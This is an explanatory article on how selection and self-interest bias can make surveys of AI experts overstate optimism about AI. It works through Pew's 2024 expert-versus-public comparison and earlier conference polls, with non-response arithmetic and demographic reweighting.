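# Selection and self-interest bias in surveys of AI experts about the value of AI

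## How a survey of experts can come out too hopeful

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) experts ask people who build or study AI what machines will be able to do, how soon, and whether people will be better off as a result. Experts tend to answer the last question more hopefully than the public. The Pew Research Center (2025), a US polling organisation, found that 56% of AI experts and 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The difference between two such shares is the expert-public gap.

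The gap is hard to interpret because two different explanations predict it. Experts know more about AI than other people do, so they may see benefits that others miss. They also have a stake in AI, because their pay, shares, grants, career or reputation may depend on how the technology fares and what people think of it. A stake can shift a person's judgment without the person noticing, and this shift is called self-interest bias. Even if every expert judges impartially, a survey can overstate experts' hope through selection bias, because the people who answer may hold different opinions from the people the pollster wants to describe.

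### Two senses of optimism

Writers on AI forecasts use the word "optimism" in two senses. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, a short analysis by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, uses it to mean expecting human-level AI early. The other sense, optimism about value, means expecting a technology's effects to be good on balance, whenever they come. Pew's figures show a gap in optimism about value.

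A researcher can expect powerful AI within five years and dread it, and in surveys, forecasts of when AI will arrive and how good it will be have not always moved together. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys of AI researchers from 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately how good or bad its long-run effect on humanity would be. Between 2016 and 2022, the year by which they gave HLMI an even chance hardly changed, from 2061 to 2060, while the median probability of an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% to 10%. In 2023, the year moved up to 2047, but the median probability was still 10%.

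### Where a sample can tilt

A survey of AI experts can be skewed towards optimism at five points: when people choose the field, when they publish or go to conferences, when the pollster looks for their addresses, when they decide whether to answer, and when they read the question.

AI Impacts argues that people who are already hopeful about progress in AI are more likely to enter the field, so experts' forecasts are more hopeful than those of randomly chosen people with the same knowledge would be. This argument is about how soon advanced AI will arrive, but it also applies to AI's value, since a student who expects AI to do harm has a reason to study something else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists "career selection" among the reasons why AI researchers' estimates of danger may be too low.

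A commenter on the forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* offered a parallel from philosophy. Most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, but it would be a mistake to conclude that most philosophers are. The parallel can be taken further, because these specialists also know the arguments about God better than other philosophers do. Their theism might be a result of studying the subject or the reason they took it up, and a poll of the specialists can't establish which.

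Self-selection of hopeful people into AI research doesn't bias a survey of what AI researchers think, because those people make up the field. It is a large problem, though, for readers who use the researchers' answers as evidence of what AI will do to people.

Conferences also filter people, so it matters a good deal whether a survey samples authors, speakers or attendees. Authors are included because reviewers accepted their papers, and reviewers of technical work rarely care what an author thinks AI will do to society. Organisers often choose speakers because they are prominent or have something to promote, so a list of speakers may lean towards people with a large stake in AI. Attendees come because the programme appeals to them, and they may not be experts.

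Surveys of event audiences can be skewed in either direction. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, whom they describe as theory-minded people who mostly do no technical work and are often critical of large claims for easy progress. They also polled participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines as broadly capable as people. Results from only one of these audiences would have reflected the conference programme as much as the views of the profession. The Harvard talk behind *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had a provocative title about AI as a threat to human existence and drew about 180 people, presumably few of whom came because they were unconcerned about that threat.

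Publication selects for certain opinions as well as certain people. AI Impacts (2015) imagines ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050, and who each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the others have no reason to, so someone who later collects forecasts from the books finds only early dates. Opinions about AI's value could be filtered in a similar way, because people who expect AI to make little difference to anybody's life are unlikely to write about its effects.

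A pollster needs a sampling frame, the list from which to draw invitees. For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published the year before at six leading AI venues. They found email addresses for 20,066, but 1,607 failed, which left 18,459. So about 15% of the authors never had the chance to answer, and their views are unknown. An author who changes jobs often loses the address printed on the paper, so the missing may include many who went to companies and many who left research. Leaving out these two groups could easily bias the results in opposite directions.

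People invited to take a survey are more likely to respond if the topic interests them. Gummer, Bartholomäus and Weiß (2026), in *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics*, review the evidence, including an experiment in which researchers got a higher response rate when the invitation didn't mention that the survey was about politics. Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004), in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, argue that refusals distort the results when the topic affects people's decision to take part, and that payment should weaken this effect by giving uninterested people another reason to respond. Survey teams in AI have tried to reduce this bias. Grace and colleagues described their survey only vaguely in the invitation and offered $50, after a pilot in which the paid group responded at a much higher rate than the unpaid one. The invitations for *Subjective Experience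 in AI Systems* (2025), a survey on whether AI could have experiences, revealed only that the topic had to do with AI, and a survey of AI researchers probably can't hide more than that.

The wording of a question can bias the answers even when the sample is perfect. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on which of several similar questions they got. The Harvard team acknowledges that asking people to assume largely unimpeded AI development may have raised their estimates of risk. The time frame could matter too, because people may think of medicines and office software when asked about the next 20 years, but of extinction when asked about "the long run".

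### The arithmetic of non-response

Non-response bias is the part of selection bias that arises because invited people who answer differ from invited people who don't. Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, give the standard formula for it. With a response rate of $r$, the average answer of the respondents is off by

$$\text{bias} = (1 - r) \times (\bar{y}_{R} - \bar{y}_{N})$$

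where $\bar{y}_{R}$ is the mean answer of the respondents and $\bar{y}_{N}$ the mean answer the non-respondents would have given. For a yes-or-no question the means are simply the shares who say yes.

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, half are enthusiasts about AI. If 30% of the enthusiasts and 15% of the others answer a survey, the sample has 150 enthusiasts and 75 others. Enthusiasts are then 67% of the sample but 50% of the field, a gap of about 17 points. The formula gives the same result. The response rate is 22.5%, so the nonresponse rate is 77.5%. Enthusiasts make up 45% of nonrespondents, about 22 points less than their share of the sample, and 0.775 times 22 points is about 17 points.

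Sending reminders may not reduce the bias. If reminders double the response rates of enthusiasts and others, to 60% and 30%, the sample is twice as large but still 67% enthusiastic, because only the ratio of the two rates matters. The odds of meeting an enthusiast in the sample are the odds in the field multiplied by that ratio. We can use this to estimate roughly how much non-response could explain. If one researcher in five is hopeful, the hopeful would have to be four times as likely to answer as their colleagues to produce an evenly split sample, which seems unlikely from non-response alone. But the same multiplication applies to who enters the field and who publishes. Suppose hopeful people are one and a half times as likely as others to enter the field, and the same is true of publishing once there and of answering the survey. An evenly divided starting group then yields a sample that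 is 77% hopeful, and the first two effects can't be detected from the response rate.

A low response rate is a reason to suspect bias, but it doesn't prove it. In an example that Groves and Couper use, respondents spend an average of $201 on clothing in a quarter. If 60% of people respond and the rest spend an average of $228, the survey's estimate is $10.80 too low. If 95% respond but the rest spend an average of $501, the estimate is $15 too low, despite the higher response rate. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between non-response and bias. It also reports that people who do volunteer work answer surveys more readily than people who don't, even within demographic groups, so pollsters can't remove the error by the usual method of giving more weight to underrepresented groups.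 Enthusiasm for AI seems more like volunteering than like age or sex. A pollster can weight a sample of researchers to the right proportion of women and professors and still have too many enthusiasts within each group.

Errors in either sample can affect the measured gap between experts and the public. Groves and Couper show that the bias in a difference between two groups is the difference between their biases. These biases cancel only under special conditions, such as when both groups have the same response rate and the same difference between people who answer and people who don't. Comparisons of experts with the public seldom come close to meeting such conditions. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* has a sample of 582 researchers, drawn from 9,407 delivered emails, and 825 members of the public, drawn from an online platform that pays its users to take surveys.

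The formula needs the opinions of the non-respondents, which are exactly what the pollster lacks. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, show what one can say without guessing at them. If a share $p$ of the respondents say yes, the true share $P$ must satisfy

$$r\,p \;\le\; P \;\le\; r\,p + (1 - r)$$

The lowest possible share of yes answers comes from assuming that every non-respondent would have said no, and the highest from assuming that every one would have said yes. The interval between them is as wide as the share of people who did not answer. Horowitz and Manski apply this method to employment in a long-running survey of young Americans. Of the people who answered, 78.0% had a job, but 18.4% of the sample did not answer, so the true employment rate was between 63.6% and 82.1%. Sampling error was only a percentage point or two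 at either end.

At the response rates common in surveys of AI researchers, the worst-case bounds are very wide. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 15% of those contacted took part, and 68% of participants thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Among everyone contacted, that share could be anywhere from about 10% to about 95%. The ordinary margin of error, which news reports often quote, is under two points. Nobody seriously believes either extreme, and the statistician William Cochran, who thought of such bounds in the 1950s, abandoned them because they were often too wide to be useful. But they do show how much any narrower estimate depends on an assumption about the people who didn't respond.

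Following up with non-respondents can narrow worst-case bounds. Coppock and colleagues (2017) discuss combining these bounds with double sampling, in which researchers draw a random sample of the non-respondents and try much harder to get answers from them. If 60% of that sample answered, the share of opinions still unknown in a survey with a 15% response rate would fall from 85% to 34%. A small follow-up can be enough when the bias is large. Groves and Couper calculate that seven non-respondents would be enough to detect the bias in the worst of their clothing examples, where 60% of people respond and the others spend $501.

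### Why experts might really be more hopeful

If experts are still more hopeful than the public after a pollster has dealt with all this, five explanations remain: knowledge, a stake in AI, benefit of the doubt, self-selection into the field, and demographic make-up. Several may be true at once, but they predict different things.

If knowledge makes people hopeful, outsiders with no stake in AI should move towards the experts' views as they learn more about it. Testing this requires comparing people who have the same stake but different knowledge. The existing evidence is weak, but it gives this explanation little support. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compared AI practitioners with members of the public, 30% of whom worked in other parts of the technology industry, and found no statistically significant difference between those technology workers and the rest of the public group. A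 general technical background did not seem to make much difference, at least among the mostly young Europeans who answered. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about the risks of AI gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, but this may be because thinking about the risks makes people worry or because worried people think about them more.

Detecting whether a stake in AI affects experts' answers requires comparing people who are equally informed but stand to gain different amounts, such as a researcher with shares in an AI company and a university researcher with the same training but no shares. Such pairs are hard to find because people with a larger stake also tend to know more. The researcher with shares, for example, has probably seen models that the company has not released. Surveying the same people as they change employers would help, though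 their knowledge would change too.

A stake in AI can bias experts' answers without making them dishonest, usually through what psychologists call motivated reasoning. People tend to accept welcome evidence if it looks sound but search unwelcome evidence for a flaw, and they usually find one because most evidence has one. The person doing this feels they are just being careful, so experts' sincerity, which is rarely in doubt, is poor evidence that their stake doesn't influence them.

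An expert may also interpret uncertain evidence in the field's favour without standing to gain anything. Years of work on a problem make its solutions vivid and its critics seem ill-informed. Part of this is what psychologists call the inside view, which is judging a project by picturing the steps that lead to success. This leaves out obstacles that nobody has thought of yet, so the outcomes of similar projects might be a better guide. If experts have this bias, their views should differ most from other people's where the evidence is thinnest, and the gap should close once the facts are known. Experts should also judge their own field more favourably than a neighbouring one they know nearly as well, which could be tested by asking researchers in two adjacent fields to judge both.

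Self-selection implies that AI researchers were hopeful about AI before they entered the field, which can be tested by asking students before they specialise and then following them. If the future AI researchers are already the hopeful ones at 19, their hope did not come from expertise or a salary. Comparing junior and senior researchers at one time is easier, but the result is harder to trust because disappointed researchers leave and the seniors who remain are the ones who stayed hopeful. AI Impacts faced a similar difficulty with forecasts of timing. People working on AGI expected it about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did, as self-selection would predict, but AI Impacts conceded that greater expertise could explain the difference equally well. It treated the gap between the groups as a rough ceiling on the size of the bias, which is sensible when no better evidence is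 available.

Demographic make-up is the easiest of the explanations to check. AI experts are disproportionately male and highly educated, and Pew Research Center found that even among experts, men were more optimistic about AI than women. Researchers can correct for this by comparing experts with members of the public of the same sex, age and education. Any part of the gap that disappears is due to demographics rather than to knowing about AI or profiting from it. Matching on income as well is risky because a high income from AI is itself a stake, so the comparison would remove some of what the researcher is trying to measure.

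### What a bias does to a judgment

When experts have a personal reason to be hopeful about AI, their optimism is weaker evidence that AI will be beneficial. They may still be right, just as a person who sells umbrellas may be right that it will rain.

Suppose an unbiased expert has a 90% chance of calling AI beneficial if it will be, and a 45% chance if it won't. Someone who began at even odds and heard this expert's favourable verdict should now favour benefit by two to one. If a stake in AI raises those chances to 95% and 76%, the same verdict supports odds of only five to four. If the expert would have said yes whatever the facts, the verdict provides no evidence, and the listener should stay at even odds. The bias therefore weakens a favourable verdict but never turns it into evidence of harm. An unfavourable verdict keeps most of its weight, supporting odds against benefit of nearly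 five to one from the biased expert, compared with five and a half to one from the unbiased expert.

Self-interest and selection can also push a survey's results toward pessimism. Researchers who study the dangers of AI depend on funders who believe in those dangers, and well-known critics of the field have reputations to protect, as its champions do. A poll of AI safety leaders selects for concern, just as a poll of start-up founders selects for hope, because people who think the danger is remote seldom make a career of working on it. Companies can also benefit from pessimism, since warning that a product is dangerously powerful advertises how powerful it is. Anyone correcting a survey for its respondents' interests therefore has to find out what those interests are first.

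## A Pew survey of conference authors and presenters, 2024

In the second half of 2024, Pew Research Center asked 1,013 people who work on AI and 5,410 US adults the same questions about it. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap of 39 percentage points between the two groups on whether AI will be good for the country. Because the wording was the same, it can't explain the gap. But Pew found the two groups in very different ways, and they were very different kinds of people.

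### How Pew found its experts

Because nobody keeps a register of AI experts, Pew's staff chose 21 conferences from 2023 and 2024, with advice from three outside specialists, and listed everyone who had presented at them or published in their proceedings. The conferences included big research meetings such as NeurIPS and AAAI, trade events such as Ai4 and the AI Summit New York, and meetings on AI in government, finance and health care. Pew researcher Brian Kennedy explains in *Why and how we compared the public's views of artificial intelligence* that the team worried about missing women and Black and Hispanic researchers. The team therefore included groups that meet alongside NeurIPS, such as Black in AI and Women in ML. The list also had several conferences on the ethics and fairness of AI, whose authors probably take a more critical view of the technology than the average engineer.

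For research conferences, Pew took names from published papers, or from the public list of speakers where there were no proceedings. The sample mixes authors with speakers, and because Pew didn't publish results by conference, outsiders can't check whether the speakers were more hopeful about AI than the authors. Authors probably far outnumbered speakers, because 66% of respondents worked at a college or university and only 21% at a company. Four in ten respondents were students, and four in ten were under 30.

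After removing people who lived abroad, Pew had 8,377 names. It found email addresses for 7,933 of them (95%), partly through an email-finding service. It lost far fewer people at this step than Grace and colleagues did in their 2023 survey.

Very few people responded to the first 600 invitations, sent in August. Pew then waited for the academic year to begin and rewrote the invitation to be more attractive and to "emphasize topic salience". It also offered a $25 gift card to a random half of 400 people and, after seeing the results, to everyone. The response rate was 12%, counting people on the list without an address as non-respondents. The new wording probably drew in more people who care about AI, and the payment probably offset some of that effect.

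Non-response alone is unlikely to have produced a gap this large. If AI experts as a whole were no more hopeful than the public, with 17% expecting a positive effect, then about 40% of the hopeful experts and only 6% of the others would have had to answer to produce a sample that was 56% hopeful at a response rate of 12%. A difference that large would be extraordinary, but a smaller one is quite possible. If hopeful experts were one and a half times as likely to answer as their colleagues, the true share of hopeful experts would be about 46%.

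Pew published the expert answers unweighted because weighting requires reliable figures for the size of each group in the field, and none exist. McClain and colleagues therefore state that the results represent only the experts who responded. Kennedy answered "No" when asked whether the results represent all AI experts. The published margin of error of 3.1 points covers only chance variation.

The public sample came from Pew's American Trends Panel, whose members Pew recruits by mail from randomly chosen home addresses and surveys regularly on many subjects. Of the members invited, 91% took part, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who refused to join the panel or later left it. Although that is lower than the experts' 12%, the public sample is more trustworthy. Pew can weight it to match the population on sex, age, race, education, party and volunteering. People also joined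 the panel without knowing that it would ask them about AI, so interest in AI can't have had much influence on who is in it.

### What the two groups expected

Over the next 20 years, 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States, while 15% of experts and 35% of the public expected a negative one. A quarter of the experts chose "very positive", compared with 4% of the public. More of the public were unsure, but excluding unsure respondents barely changes the gap, with 60% of experts and 20% of the public expecting a positive impact.

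Experts also felt more positive than the public about AI in daily life. Among experts, 47% were more excited than concerned and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among the public, 11% were more excited and 51% more concerned. The groups were even further apart on whether AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, with 76% of experts and 24% of the public thinking it was.

The gap varied greatly when Pew asked about particular parts of American life, as the percentages expecting a positive effect show:

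| Effect of AI over 20 years on | Experts | Public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 73 | 23 | 50 |
| The economy | 69 | 21 | 48 |
| Medical care | 84 | 44 | 40 |
| School education | 61 | 24 | 37 |
| Arts and entertainment | 48 | 20 | 28 |
| News | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Elections | 11 | 9 | 2 |

Experts shared some of the public's worries about AI, so their answers reflected more than a general warm feeling about it. More experts than members of the public expected AI to harm elections (61% and 50%). Experts were about as worried as the public about people getting false information from AI (70% and 66%) and about biased decisions (55% of each group). Majorities of both groups wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, feared that the government would regulate it too little, and had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

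A sceptic could reply that these are easy concessions, because people may blame the propagandist when AI is used to spoil an election but credit the field when AI improves a diagnosis. This might explain the answers on elections and news. It fits less well with the 55% of experts who lacked confidence in AI companies, which employ many of their colleagues and are likely to hire many of their students.

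The answers about jobs are harder to attribute to knowledge. Experts were less likely than the public to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country (39% and 64%), and much less likely to be very worried about job losses (25% and 56%). Yet they did think AI could replace people in some occupations. They were more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% and 33%) and lawyers (38% and 23%), and about as likely to expect fewer for software engineers (50% and 48%). Many of them must therefore have assumed either that the losses would be small overall or that new work would appear elsewhere. AI researchers know more than most people about which tasks a machine can do, but whether an economy replaces the jobs it loses is a question about labour markets, and a machine-learning degree doesn't help much with that. An expert might settle that uncertainty in the field's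 favour.

### How much of the gap is demographic

Men made up 74% of the expert sample and women 21%, and their answers differed sharply. Among experts, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, but only 36% of women did. Among the public, the shares were 22% and 12%. An expert sample with equal numbers of men and women would therefore have a positive share of

$$0.5 \times 63 + 0.5 \times 36 = 49.5$$

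The public sample already has about equal numbers of each, so its figure stays at 17%. The gap shrinks from 39 points to 32.5, which means that five-sixths of it remains. The same calculation for the other two main questions gives similar results (all figures are percentages or percentage points):

| Question | Men experts | Women experts | Experts, equal numbers | Public | Original gap | Gap left |
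|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive effect on the US | 63 | 36 | 49.5 | 17 | 39 | 32.5 |
| More excited than concerned | 53 | 30 | 41.5 | 11 | 36 | 30.5 |
| Will benefit personally | 81 | 64 | 72.5 | 24 | 52 | 48.5 |

Only about 210 women answered the expert survey, so the figure of 49.5% could be off by about four points through chance alone.

The gap between experts and the public on AI's effect on the country is 41 points among men and 24 among women. If knowledge of AI were the main reason for experts' hope, it would be odd for the gap to be so much larger among men. The women in the sample may have worked on different subjects. Pew deliberately included conferences on fairness and ethics, and if women were more likely to come from those, their speciality would explain part of the difference between the sexes. Answers split by both sex and conference would settle this, but Pew hasn't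 published them.

One can also reweight the public to match the experts' mix of men and women. This raises the public's positive share from 17% to only 20%, because sex makes less difference among the public than among experts. This method also works for race, where the experts can't be reweighted because Pew had too few Black and Hispanic experts to publish separate results. Half of the expert sample was Asian, and among the public 31% of Asian adults expected a positive effect, compared with 15% of White adults. A public with the experts' racial mix would be about 24% positive. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on 551 Asian adults, most of whom Pew interviewed in English.

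Age matters little. Among experts, 57% of those under 30 were positive, compared with 54% of those aged 45 or over. Matching the public's age distribution to that of the experts would raise the public's positive share by about a point. If the effects of sex, race and age added up, they would explain about 11 points of the 39-point gap. They probably overlap, so their combined contribution is likely to be smaller.

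Education could matter more than sex, because 86% of the experts had a postgraduate degree, compared with roughly one in seven US adults. Pew published the public's answers by sex, age and race but not by education, so the same calculation isn't possible. For education to explain the 32.5 points that remain after equalising the sexes, half of the US adults with a postgraduate degree would have to expect a positive effect from AI, but only about 12% of everyone else. That 38-point difference would be nearly four times the difference by sex. Education may well explain part of the remaining gap, but it is hard to believe that it explains all of it.

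### Stake or knowledge

Among experts who worked at companies, 63% were hopeful about AI's effect on the country, compared with 55% of those at universities. Company employees were also more likely to be excited (54% vs. 45%) and to expect to benefit personally (80% vs. 75%). These differences are consistent with self-interest, but they are small. The sample included only about 210 company employees, so the eight-point difference in hopefulness about the country is barely larger than chance could produce. If the company employees had answered as the academics did, the overall percentage of positive answers would have fallen by less than two points. Company salaries and stock therefore can't explain much of the 39-point gap in this sample.

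University and company experts differed far more in their opinion of the companies. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of company experts. A stake in a company would produce this pattern, since few people like to think their employer is irresponsible. But company employees also see safety work that outsiders don't, and researchers who distrust companies tend not to join them.

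University researchers have a stake too, through their grants and reputations, and many of the students in the sample presumably hoped to work at one of the companies. Comparing the two sectors tests the effect of being on a company's payroll but reveals little about the effect of interests the sectors share.

That 76% of experts expected to benefit personally from AI suggests they had a stake in it, but they may also have been right. People with AI skills were in great demand in 2024, and the experts were already getting more out of the technology than other people were. Nearly all of them had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Among users, 61% of experts had found chatbots extremely or very helpful, compared with 33% of the public. Someone with that experience could reasonably expect to gain from AI. But even an accurate expectation of personal gain can bias a person's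 judgment about whether others will benefit.

Experts who expected to gain from AI were not always hopeful about its effect on the country. Since 76% expected to benefit personally and only 56% expected a positive effect on the United States, at least 20% must have expected a personal benefit but not a positive effect on the country. Among women, the minimum is 28%.

Even so, expected personal benefit could account statistically for the whole gap. Suppose that, in both groups, only people who expected to gain personally were hopeful about the country. Then 74% of the experts who expected to gain would have to be hopeful (56 out of 76), and 71% of the members of the public who did (17 out of 24). On this assumption, the experts were more hopeful as a group almost entirely because more of them expected to gain. The assumption is extreme, and checking it would require a table of each group's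 answers to both questions together, which Pew hasn't published. Such a table still wouldn't reveal the cause. People may be hopeful about the country because they expect to gain, or they may expect to gain because they think AI will be good for everyone.

Members of the public also have a stake in AI, which on balance gives them reason to view it negatively. Among US adults, 43% thought AI was more likely to harm than to benefit them. A cashier who fears losing a job to AI has as much reason to judge it harshly as a researcher has to judge it favorably. So even if self-interest produced most of the gap between the two groups, we couldn't tell from the survey whose answers it had distorted more.

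Pew also interviewed 30 of the experts for about half an hour each, choosing roughly equal numbers of men and women and of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian experts from the 57% of respondents who were willing. Their reasons for hope were mostly practical, such as automating tedious work and diagnosing diseases like breast cancer more accurately. One looked forward to AI automating coding while acknowledging that it competed with their own job, which is the opposite of what simple self-interest predicts. Another expected AI to destroy far more jobs than it creates. These interviews make it harder to dismiss the experts as salespeople, but they can't show whether the experts' views come from knowledge or bias, because biased experts can be just as sincere.

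The survey also can't show whether people entered the field because they were already hopeful about AI. Pew questioned the experts only once, when half of them had already spent between five and ten years on AI or related subjects, and has no record of what they believed before they started. Younger and older experts gave nearly identical answers, which suggests that hope doesn't grow much over a career. This could be because people were hopeful before they entered the field, because they became hopeful in their first years of study, or because those who were disappointed left.

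### The public since 2024

Pew has continued to survey the public, but its latest expert figures are from autumn 2024. The public's answers to the question about excitement and concern have hardly changed since then. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 11% in 2024 to 9%, which is within the margin of error.

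Public opinion on jobs has changed more. Pew Research Center (2026) repeated its question about the number of jobs over the next 20 years in the same words, and the share of adults expecting fewer rose from 64% to 71%. If the experts' figure were still 39%, the gap would have grown from 25 points to 32, but experts may also have become more worried during two years in which AI improved quickly.

Young adults seem to have changed the most. In 2024, people under 30 were the most hopeful age group in the public sample, with 21% expecting a positive effect on the country and 31% a negative one. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026, 48% of them expected a negative effect on society, a larger share than in any older group. Among all adults, 40% expected a negative effect, up from 35%, and 16% a positive one. The later question asked about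 "society" instead of "the U.S.", so part of the change may come from the wording, but wording can't easily explain why young adults' views changed so much more than everyone else's. Because 40% of Pew's experts were under 30, a new survey would show whether young researchers have become more negative about AI along with other people their age or whether working in the field has prevented that change.

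The size of any gap also depends on the answer options a poll offers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In Pew's survey, 9% were positive and 37% chose the middle answer, while in a Quinnipiac University poll, 34% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. On Pew's 20-year question in 2024, a third of the public and almost a quarter of the experts chose the middle option, and nobody knows how they would have answered without it.

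The public trend is also a weak test of whether knowledge makes people hopeful. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in late 2022 to 48% in February 2026. Chatbot use rose from 33% in 2024 to 49%, although Pew changed the question slightly. Excitement fell from 15% to 9% during these years, which suggests that familiarity alone doesn't lead people to share the experts' view. The trend doesn't rule out that real expertise makes people more hopeful, because people can use a chatbot without understanding how it works, and much of what they heard may have been bad news.

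## Polls of conference audiences, 1973 to 2013

Pew's published results can't show how much its choice of conferences mattered. Some older and much smaller polls give better evidence of how much the opinion of "AI experts" depends on where pollsters find them. Most were polls of the audience at a single event, and in the largest, four separate groups of experts answered the same questions. None included a sample of the public, so they can't be used to measure the gap between expert and public opinion.

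### The early polls

In 1973 Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Most thought that success in AI would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to wither. About half of those who answered rated the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs as negligible, most of the others rated it as substantial, and a few rated it as overwhelming.

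Nobody seems to know how Michie's respondents were chosen. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, describe them as people at a lecture series in London. But AI Impacts, in *Michie Survey*, found almost nothing about the method in Michie's account and could not tell whether Michie had run the poll.

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a poll of 21 people at the 2009 meeting of an annual conference for researchers who wanted to build AGI. All but four were doing AI research. The paper forms were not anonymous, and Ben Goertzel was a prominent AGI researcher, so the respondents were answering a colleague. They estimated the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if the first machine to pass the Turing test, by conversing well enough to pass as a person, came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company.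 Four people put the chance above 60% in all three cases, and the other answers varied widely. The poll had no matching question about good outcomes.

Respondents also had to imagine that AGI research received $100 billion a year. Most did not expect this to speed progress much. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a magazine summary of the results, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) argue that this scepticism was very likely sincere, since the respondents were the people who would gain most from the money. That is a reasonable reply to the charge that the experts were simply lobbying. But several respondents wanted modest grants for many groups with different approaches, which is also what a researcher in a small, unfashionable group would want. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a typo also meant that some respondents had to imagine $1 billion rather than $100 billion.

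A poll of the same conference's 2011 audience looked much more optimistic. Mills, in *AGI-11 survey*, reports that 60 people answered the emailed poll, out of more than 200 registrations, and that about 85% of them marked as true the statement that AGI would be a net positive for humankind. The two audiences may not have differed much, though, since someone who sees a 40% chance of disaster can still mark that statement true. The four pessimists of 2009, who were 19% of that sample, would presumably have marked it false, as about 15% did in 2011.

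*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) used a better question, in which each respondent divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The survey polled the audience of a machine intelligence conference run by the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre where both Sandberg and Bostrom worked. About 41% responded (35 people). Most of the probability went to the two extremes. Many individuals gave a lot of weight to both, so the result wasn't due to a split between optimists and pessimists.

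Philosophers, AI researchers and other academics in this audience did not differ significantly in the outcomes they expected. This is weak evidence, because with six philosophers and eight AI researchers, only an enormous difference would have been detectable. Still, one would expect this result if a conference's topic attracts people who already think alike, whatever their discipline. AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* notes that a meeting about AI's impact on the world naturally appeals to researchers who expect a large impact soon. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves warned that they had polled "an already self-selected group".

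### Four groups, one questionnaire

The 2012–2013 survey in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* is more informative because Müller and Bostrom gave four groups the same questionnaire and published each group's answers.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference, 2011 | 88 | 43 | 49% | 25% |
| AGI conferences, 2012 | 111 | 72 | 65% | 42% |
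| Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 17% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 100% |

Groups that knew the pollsters better responded at higher rates. Müller had organised the philosophy conference, but its audience got the invitation more than a year later. The pair had organised or hosted the two AGI meetings, where they announced the poll about ten days before sending it. Most of the Greek researchers and the highly cited authors had probably never heard of either man, and the Greek group received only a message to its mailing list. A few people belonged to more than one group, and their answers count once in each.

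The survey defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a lower bar than the one Grace and colleagues later used. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The first four rows of the table show each group's average, and the last two show the overall result recalculated with different weights.

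| Group | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| AGI | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Greek association | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| Most cited authors | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All, as published | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| All, equal weight per group | 24 | 30 | 19 | 14 | 14 |
| All, if response rates had been equal | 26 | 30 | 19 | 13 | 12 |

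Every group thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one. But the two conference audiences put the probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 35% or 36%, compared with 19% in the Greek association and 21% among the most cited authors. The paper doesn't give the standard deviation of individual answers to this question. If it was 25 points, which seems plausible, the 15-point difference between the AGI audience and the most cited authors would be 2.7 times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

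Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but by their own account the vast majority of the AGI audience did technical work. A simpler description is that the two gloomier groups had chosen to attend a conference about what AI is or could become, while the two more hopeful groups had not been selected for interest in that subject. People may attend such conferences because they are worried, or attending may make them worried. The AGI audience had just been to Oxford for two meetings, one about the risks of AGI, although only seven of the 111 participants attended that one alone.

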